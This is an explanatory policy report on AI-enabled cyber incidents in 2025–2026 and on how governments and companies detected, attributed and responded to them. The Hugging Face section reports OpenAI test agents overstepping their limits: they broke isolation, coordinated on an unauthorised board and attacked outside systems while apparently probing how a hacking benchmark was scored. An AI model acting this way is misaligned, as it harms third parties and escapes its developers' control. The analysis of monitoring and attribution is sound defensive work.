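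Services Australia's five days matter much more if the damage spreads. If the damage doubles every 4 days, it grows about 2.4-fold in 5 days, so more than half of the total would occur after the email arrived. The damage could not keep doubling at that rate for the full 88 days, because 22 doublings would turn $1 million into about $4 trillion, more than Australia's economy produces in a year.

Data theft would be different, because if the portal had held patient records, the intruder might have copied them on the first morning, before anyone could respond. An ordinary criminal breach at the Australian fertility company Monash IVF shows how little time there can be. iTnews' *Monash IVF says hackers used social engineering to copy patient data* reports that the company identified the intrusion between 1 and 2 December 2026, but the attackers had already copied health information and possibly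 bank details. Monash IVF could still warn its patients within days to be suspicious of unexpected calls and emails. With an 88-day delay, fraudsters would have had almost three months to target patients who had no reason to be suspicious.

A determined intruder might also have gone beyond the portal by using the stolen credentials or leaving a file that let them return. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* that attackers can combine several less serious flaws to cause serious harm, and can move quickly from the first breach to theft, extortion or disruption. It advises executives to accept that public services may briefly go offline for urgent repairs. Services Australia eventually took the portal offline, but only after its staff had confirmed the flaw.

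The delays also look long compared with the speed of current attacks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI's 29-day delay was about 70 times as long as that, and the five and a half days between its email and the shutdown were about 13 times as long. The comparison is rough, because Burke's figure presumably covers flaws that attackers already know about, and no one besides OpenAI appears to have known about this one.

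A criminal would not have sent an email reporting the break-in, and this matters more than any of the calculations. OpenAI discovered the break-in because it had kept records of its agent's actions and chose to search them. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private computers, no developer would have had such records. Services Australia would have had to notice the intruder itself, which it had not done in 83 days, so the response could have taken far longer than 88 days.

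Limiting which models companies could release in Australia would not have prevented this incident, because OpenAI had not released the model anywhere. An agent with internet access can affect a country while its developer is still testing it abroad, so limits based on a country's capacity to respond may have to cover testing as well as release.

### The police and the law

In September, Albanese promised urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police, and said there would "obviously be legal consequences". In early November, the police said that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, Information Age reported. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the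 law.

The government has not published its legal reasoning. Burke's comment that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded" suggests that ministers see a gap in the law when a company's model does something nobody at the company intended. The police never investigated, so their statement does not settle whether that gap exists.

### What the government has committed to

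Alongside the disclosure, the government ordered a rapid review of whether its laws and procedures were fit for an AI-related cyber incident. According to the *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the review was to cover reporting rules, the government's own channels for passing information, the duties of AI companies, penalties, and the security of government networks. The department carried it out with several agencies, including Services Australia and the ASD, whose own responses were under review.

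On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published them but withheld the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the review had confirmed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders cannot check that claim against the evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the 83 days in which the agency apparently noticed nothing.

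The wording of the recommendations, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is cautious on the points that concern AI companies:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them.
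- Recommendation 8 is to consider reforming the criminal law. Options include penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

By accepting these recommendations, the government committed to examining the options. Acceptance creates no new duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Some news coverage overstated the change. Computertrends, for example, said the measures obliged companies to report immediately.

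Ministers promised more than the recommendations called for. They announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and said the AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. The government plans to introduce the legislation in parliament in 2027. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, reports that the government will also consider six obligations for AI companies, including security controls throughout development, rapid notification and independent evaluation. As of early December, none of these obligations was in force.

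A reporting deadline would have shortened one of the three delays. If companies had to notify the government within, say, three days of finding an incident, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August. The response time would then have fallen from 88 days to 62, assuming Services Australia took the same time to react. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a duty to report starts only when a company knows it has something to report.

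A duty to report incidents also gives companies a reason not to search for them. OpenAI faced a political backlash because it searched its old records, and if it had never searched, it would have had nothing to disclose. Legal protection for prompt reports would reduce that incentive, and a separate duty to monitor agents during testing would address it more directly. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that fines would not be enough for such wealthy companies and that their leaders should be criminally liable. Criminal liability might lead them to test models more carefully, but it might also make them more reluctant to volunteer what they find.

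Australia will also need people who can find and trace such incidents without a developer's help. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the federal police, told a parliamentary committee that governments and police need to get better at identifying, attributing and responding to malicious AI activity, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. In the Medicare case, Australian officials didn't have to work out who was responsible, because OpenAI named itself in the email.

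## Working out who was responsible: Hugging Face, South Korean banks and the 2025 espionage campaign

Unlike in the Medicare case, investigators usually have to work out who was responsible, and the best evidence may be on a computer that the victim cannot search. "Responsible" can refer to the AI system that took the actions, the company or customer running it, or the person or government behind that customer. Investigators may identify one of these and never the others.

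In three incidents, different organisations did most of this work.

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Espionage campaign, 2025 | South Korean financial firms, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known to notice | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic, the developer | The banks |
| Who attributed it | OpenAI, the developer | Anthropic | CrowdStrike, an outside security company |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's records of its own agents | Activity on Anthropic's accounts | Files that the attacker left exposed |
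| Result | OpenAI's agents, confirmed by OpenAI | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Probably a Chinese speaker seeking money, not identified |

### Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence

The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July 2026. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that an intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, had flagged the intrusion. By then, the company had closed the flaw, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, so containment took about five days at most.

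Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the intruder had done on its systems, and it concluded that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". But it could not tell which model powered the agents, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the attack to the police and hired forensic specialists. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach only to an unnamed attacker's agents.

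OpenAI had the missing information, because the agents were its own and it kept records of its tests. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. By his account, OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI (2026) published a statement the next day.

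Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, too late to shorten the response at Hugging Face. It mattered more for other organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into some of their systems. Hugging Face could not have identified these organisations from its own logs, but OpenAI could look for them, and its search of old records later turned up the Medicare break-in.

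Safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. When staff asked hosted models to analyse the log, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers instead. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The company stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

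### What the August reports added

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. METR found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had recognised a swarm from the outside, but reconstructing how the agents had organised it required OpenAI's records.

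Those records also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In late July, Fortune reported that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. Hiding the answers to prevent a repeat would not remove an agent's reason to investigate the scoring.

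OpenAI found that the behaviour that led to the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, CyberScoop reported. It also found that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach and failed to act on them. Keeping records was evidently not enough, because someone also had to review them in time. OpenAI's technical report argues that the system-level safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI was monitoring its customers more closely than its own experiments.

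METR and Redwood partly checked OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so our knowledge of events between May and early July comes mainly from OpenAI's own publications. For the week they examined, though, these outsiders had enough access to revise the popular explanation of the attack, which is more scrutiny than a developer's account of an incident usually gets.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

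On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding behaviour its developers want. The two-week pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' report on the planned rewrite of OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

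In its technical report, OpenAI also set out longer-term changes. It is strengthening isolation, monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, and bringing incident response under one central process. The attack came mainly from an internal research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The pause could not have helped Hugging Face, which had contained the attack a month before the announcement. At most it lowered the chance of another incident while OpenAI improved its controls. It was narrow, and OpenAI decided when to end it. But OpenAI could pause the right work only because it knew whose agents were involved. If the attacker had been an anonymous group running an open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had nobody to ask for a pause.

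### Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign

Anthropic had found an attacker among its customers the year before. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* describes the case as the first AI-orchestrated cyberattack that Anthropic reported, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published on 13 November, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government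 agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

The spies were using Anthropic's own AI system, so Anthropic did not have to identify the system involved. It could also see targets in many countries at once, which let it warn organisations that could see only their own systems and might not have noticed anything. The full response time is harder to work out, because Anthropic gave the date it detected the campaign but seems not to have published when the campaign began.

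Outside experts could not check much of this. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without supplying threat intelligence that others could verify. Other critics noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that organisations can use to search their own systems for the same intruder.

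Outsiders had to trust Anthropic on two claims in particular. One was its estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, which nobody could check without the session records. The other was the link to the Chinese state. A developer can see a customer's requests and some account details, but not who employs the customer. Analysts have to infer that from the choice of targets, working habits and similarities to earlier campaigns, and Anthropic did not publish enough of that reasoning for others to test it.

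Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, since publishing it would teach spies what to hide, and it may have shown the authorities more. It also had a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, though admitting that spies had used its product was unlikely to help its image. Its account is credible on what happened inside its own service, but less reliable on who was behind it.

### CrowdStrike's investigation in South Korea

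*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the South Korean attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. KB Kookmin Bank noticed signs of a leak that day, shut down the affected server and blocked the intruder's route. Shinhan Bank disclosed on 1 October that the intruder had reached data on more than 25,000 customers, and Hana Bank reported a leak affecting 89 customers the next day. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review* reports that the Financial Services Commission, the industry's regulator, held an emergency meeting that afternoon. The commission told firms to share the network addresses used in the attacks and their records of attempted intrusions.

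The known scale of the attacks grew from seven firms and more than 67,000 people on 5 October (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*) to 16 firms and about 100,000 records nine days later (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Some of the increase may reflect firms discovering older intrusions after the regulator told them to look. South Korea had to find its victims one firm at a time, whereas Anthropic could count the targets in the espionage case from its own records.

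On 7 October, a week after the first reports, CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Artex is an open-source AI agent for penetration testing. Investigators had seen some of the same network addresses in intrusions at several firms. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, CrowdStrike linked one address to a server where the attacker had left a folder open to the internet. A file there led to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the attacker's settings and Claude Code session histories.

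The attacker had left copies of the sessions in the open, so CrowdStrike could read the kind of record that a developer normally holds. In one session, the user asked where hackers sell stolen Korean data, which suggests a financial motive. In another, the user requested a résumé and supplied personal details. CrowdStrike thinks these probably belong to the attacker but could not establish this definitively. According to *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, a man who answered the telephone number in the report said he knew nothing about the matter.

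CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker, based on the Chinese-made tool and the Chinese-language prompts. The tool is weak evidence because anybody could download it, and Google's researchers had seen several groups using it since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The prompts are better evidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, but they don't show which country the attacker was from, since people speak Chinese in many countries. Some headlines went further than CrowdStrike's finding, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

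Unlike Anthropic in 2025, CrowdStrike published indicators of compromise, which others could build on. Within four days the Seoul security company Logpresso had connected a username in the report to a group that sells attacks which overload websites with traffic. According to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*, Logpresso cautioned that the links between accounts did not prove who had carried out the hacks, and it could not rule out that several people were involved. It suggested comparing stolen login details with the subscriber records of cloud companies, so even an outside investigation needed records held by a private company.

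Publishing also had a drawback. Somebody deleted the account with that username on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report came out. A new account with the same name then denied involvement, and it is unclear whether the same person ran both.

### Whether the models were open-weight

The attacker mainly used the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). DeepSeek v4.1-flash and GLM-5.3 appear to be open-weight. Both were included in comparisons of open-weight models in September 2026, DeepSeek in VentureBeat's *'Better than DeepSeek'* and GLM-5.3 in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Claude is not open-weight, and Grok 4.6 does not seem to be.

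CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller or an intermediary service rather than running the model privately. If so, a company processed the requests and may still have a record of them. But it may be a small company in another country that keeps few logs and has no reason to answer the South Korean police.

Resellers also weaken the evidence available to developers of closed models. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column relaying a report by The Information, describes an office building in Beijing where six of about thirty tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models. A developer might then see the reseller's account and not the customer's. It could still notice hacking and close the account, but the customer could buy access from another reseller.

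No published evidence shows whether Anthropic noticed the attacker's use of Claude in the South Korean case before CrowdStrike's report. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Most of what CrowdStrike described involved Claude Code, which the attacker also used with other companies' models, so Anthropic may have seen only part of the activity.

### What is lost when the model runs privately

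When an attacker uses a hosted model, someone else has a copy of the conversation. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, there may be no such copy, and there is no account to close. Investigators then lose the chance of an early warning from the developer, a record of the reasoning behind the attack, and a list of the other victims.

Losing the list of victims may do the most harm. Suppose an attacker breaks into ten organisations, and each loses $5 million a day until it contains the intrusion. Five notice after 10 days, and five take 88 days, as long as the Medicare case lasted. Together they lose 5 × 10 × $5 million + 5 × 88 × $5 million = $2.45 billion. If a developer spots the campaign on day 10 and warns all ten, and they act at once, they lose $500 million. The numbers are invented, and real organisations would take time to act, but in this example a warning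 based on the developer's records prevents about four-fifths of the damage.

Attackers seem to be moving towards models they run themselves. The OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in August the South Korean security company Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, had used and experimented with language models on its own machines. In late October, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used Artex, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike could not identify a second model the group used. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Vapor Panda may have cut its costs by running models itself. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. A company hosting the model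 could notice a customer using that many tokens for hacking, but nobody outside the group would notice if it ran the model on its own machines.

Still, analysts named both groups. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 through its servers and malicious software, and recognised the group without a developer's help. Private models remove one kind of evidence but leave the traditional kinds, which work best against established groups. A newcomer with a downloaded model and no past campaigns is much harder to recognise, and AI tools let such people attempt more than they could before. The South Korean attacker may have been a newcomer, and CrowdStrike learned as much as it did partly because that person was careless.

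Open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, so developers' records are likely to be most useful for the newest capabilities and to become less useful as those capabilities spread. Withdrawing software does little to stop its misuse. Artex's author stopped distributing it in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, and the same would be true of a published model.

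Attribution can also come too late to help the first victims. Microsoft has described a separate group that used Artex and sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attributing the Hugging Face attack took nine days and CrowdStrike's report took a week, though both were quick investigations. The first victims therefore have to rely on their own monitoring. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike argues that organisations can still detect such attacks if they watch their systems around the clock, but many may not be ready to do so. When South Korean regulators reviewed 555 financial firms in early October, they found security deficiencies at 130 of them.

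## Claude Mythos Preview: delaying release so that defenders can patch

In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

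### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic claimed in its announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Developers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

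Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. One reason was that Anthropic thought no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model. Another was that the world's software was full of unrepaired flaws.

Anthropic therefore considered how well others could respond, which its safety framework mostly leaves out. Weak outside defences were a reason to delay release, but they did not determine how long the delay would last. Anthropic promised a general release once it had developed much stronger safeguards of its own, and it did not say how many flaws defenders had to fix first.

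The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, though many countries still had no member.

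Access widened again later in the year. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered defenders a successor model, Mythos 5, in August, along with $35 million of credits for open-source developers who fix flaws. In October, Anthropic divided its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for vetted security professionals, which had a single level of access, into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

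### How many flaws defenders found and fixed

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

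Better records exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in this software. The May figures below come from a copy that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
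|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if nobody reported another flaw.

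The backlog is probably less alarming than it sounds. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches. It had sent about 3,200 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. Many of the flaws are minor. The figures for the two dates are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic found in the autumn that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting the duplicates, as it explains in *About this dashboard* (2026).

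Anthropic also reported in May that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average leaves out unfinished repairs, and at the time maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported. The scheme was less than seven weeks old, so most of the repairs that could have been finished by then were quick ones.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor-quality bug reports written by AI. Anthropic was also slow to report flaws, since people had to reproduce each one and judge its severity. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

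Companies that repair their own code seem to patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. According to Anthropic, customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that the main obstacle to patching open-source software is a shortage of people to do it.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

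The AI policy researcher Helen Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Like Bernardi and colleagues, she starts from the falling cost of matching any fixed level of ability, but she adds that the best model keeps getting more expensive to train. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters, while one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people every year.

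Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anybody with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying indefinitely to keep a dangerous AI ability from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive, and that governments should instead use the time before it spreads to prepare.

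Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, as Anthropic did. Researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. She warns that even a well-used buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly, and she does not present it as a solution to AI systems that escape human control.

She does not measure the buffer, but the lag between the best models and open-weight ones gives a rough idea of its length. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models are about 4 months behind, while the UK AI Security Institute estimates 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses an estimate of about 8 months. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which is 8 to 14 months after the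 April announcement.

| Length of buffer | End date, counting from 7 April 2026 | Open-source patches at 23 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | about 400 |
| 7 months | November 2026 | about 690 |
| 8 months | December 2026 | about 790 |
| 14 months | June 2027 | about 1,400 |

Even the longest of these buffers would leave most of the 5,087 reported flaws unpatched. Doubling the buffer from 4 months to 8 would produce about 400 more patches, and so would doubling the weekly patching rate during a 4-month buffer. Only the faster rate would still help after the buffer ended.

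The end dates are guesses, because open models could take more or less time to match Mythos Preview at hacking than the average lag across skills. Attackers also do not have to wait for an open model if they can get around the safeguards on a hosted one.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who study AI and cybersecurity, compare the buffer to a pandemic lockdown. China's early lockdowns stopped COVID-19 from spreading, but low vaccination among older people led to a wave of deaths when they ended. Similarly, Glasswing gives well-staffed software companies a head start but does little by itself for a hospital or port that cannot hire security experts. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the defenders who most need help, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools.

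### The claim that exploitation time fell to ten hours

The buffer also has to cover the time organisations take to install a patch, and they have to install it sooner if attackers move faster. If Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, is right that attackers now need about 10 hours rather than two and a half years, organisations have almost no time to do so.

The two numbers resemble figures published elsewhere, but there is no firm evidence that his remark was based on them. Slipstream Cyber, a security company, cites the SANS Institute, a training organisation, as finding that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. Foxxe Labs' blog post *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* cites the security company Mandiant for a median of 10 hours between the public announcement of a flaw and the first working exploit. Both figures are second-hand,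 so neither is strong evidence.

If Burke's claim joins these figures, it compares a mean with a median, which can differ greatly. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws after 10 hours each and a tenth after 18 years, the mean is about 1.8 years and the median is 10 hours. Such long delays do occur, since Australian officials recorded an attack in 2025–26 on a flaw that dated from 2008. The figures may also measure different intervals, because a working exploit can exist before any attack, and the count might start when somebody discovers a flaw, announces it or patches it.

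The Australian Signals Directorate's own reports show a much smaller change. In 2022–23, attackers exploited one in five newly announced flaws within 48 hours of a patch or advice, and half within two weeks, according to iTnews' *Gov to create safe harbour for companies under cyber attack*. The government was already warning that attacks sometimes came within hours, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Release of the annual Cyber Threat Report 2022-23* (2023). In 2025–26, attackers usually exploited flaws within two weeks, and sometimes within two days, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Says AI Could Shorten the Time Needed to Exploit Cyber Flaws* (2026).

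Burke is probably right that the fastest attackers now need only hours, but his claim suggests a far larger change than his own government's data show. Two weeks is a better estimate for ordinary attacks, though the directorate expects AI to shorten the time further over the coming year. Even by that standard, OpenAI's 29-day delay in warning Services Australia was about twice as long as it should have been.

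How long attackers need to exploit a flaw after its patch is released affects what an organisation has to do. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install each patch. If attackers need two weeks, the hospital is exposed for 16 days, and it could avoid this by installing patches within a week. If attackers need 10 hours, taking a week would still leave it exposed for more than six days, so it would also need a way to notice and limit intrusions.

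### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, two serious flaws in the programming language PHP showed how organisations respond in practice. An estimated 70 per cent of the world's websites and web applications use PHP, and every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. An attacker could use them to run commands on a server, as OpenAI's agent had done in the Medicare portal, or to read the server's memory, which might contain passwords.

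Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the flaws separately with the help of AI. Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Calif found them in August. Wiz used its own tool along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers said the underlying flaws were decades old, but proving they could be exploited took a chain of steps that human researchers could barely manage. None of the named models was Mythos Preview, so withholding it had not kept this kind of ability to one company.

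Calif and Wiz reported the flaws privately to PHP's developers, and the usual practice is to allow up to 90 days before publishing. The flaws stayed secret for 51 to 81 days, depending on when in August Calif found them. Then somebody apparently leaked details on social media, and the researchers had to publish early.

PHP's developers had patches ready by Wednesday 21 October. That night the Australian Signals Directorate announced an outage that might be affecting government websites, including its own. On Thursday morning, the sites of the Australian Bureau of Statistics and of Jobs and Skills Australia, a government workforce agency, were also unavailable. They came back soon after. A spokesperson for Burke said some sites were down while staff dealt with the risk. Information Age reported that the government had taken down several sites and urgently patched them.

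Several other governments temporarily closed sites for the same reason, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi*. The flaws also affected Wikipedia and the Internet Archive.

This was much faster than in the Medicare case, when Services Australia took more than five days to switch off one portal after OpenAI's email. The October warning came from known researchers, with a patch and worldwide publicity, whereas OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox full of hoaxes. But the outages only show which agencies acted, because an agency that ignored the warning would have stayed online.

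Attackers may also have started first. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon used honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders, to detect attempted attacks about four days before the announcement. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, said attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes of the announcement and reached the millions shortly after. The next Tuesday, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws.

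O'Reilly knew of no confirmed break-ins at that point, though he noted that they usually come to light weeks or months later. The quick patching may have prevented serious harm at the Australian sites, but it is too early to know.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on resilience rather than rely on restricting who can have powerful models. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology.

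They object to restrictions partly because they doubt that governments could enforce them, since a restriction fails if even one capable developer somewhere ignores it. Restrictions would also leave a few companies in control of AI, and if thousands of businesses depend on the same few models, one weakness could affect them all. Toner also worries about enforcement but welcomes short delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A request for a marketing email doesn't show whether the sender will use it for fraud. Email filters, browsers and banks have more context and can block the fraud whoever wrote the message. In cybersecurity, software developers can run AI tools on their own code before they release it, which gives them an advantage over attackers who see only the finished product.

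Project Glasswing offers evidence for both sides. Companies repaired thousands of flaws in their own software with a publicly available model, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. And in the PHP case, two companies found the flaws with other models while Mythos Preview was still on restricted release. But secrecy protected websites for weeks after Calif's discovery. This secrecy restricted information about two flaws and left everybody free to use the models, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it more easily than a ban on releasing a model.

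Their expectation of slow change is a problem for their own proposal. If they are right, hospitals and water companies will be slow to adopt AI defences, while criminals are not held back by procurement rules or old equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that many poorly defended organisations have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection before these organisations adopt AI defences, and a temporary restriction would then be justified.

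### When patching is not enough

A patch protects people who install it, but it can also help attackers exploit systems that haven't been updated. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw. This is particularly easy with open-source software, because the change is public. Anthropic follows the common practice of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of a flaw, but this delay gives less protection if an AI model can work out the flaw from the patch in minutes.

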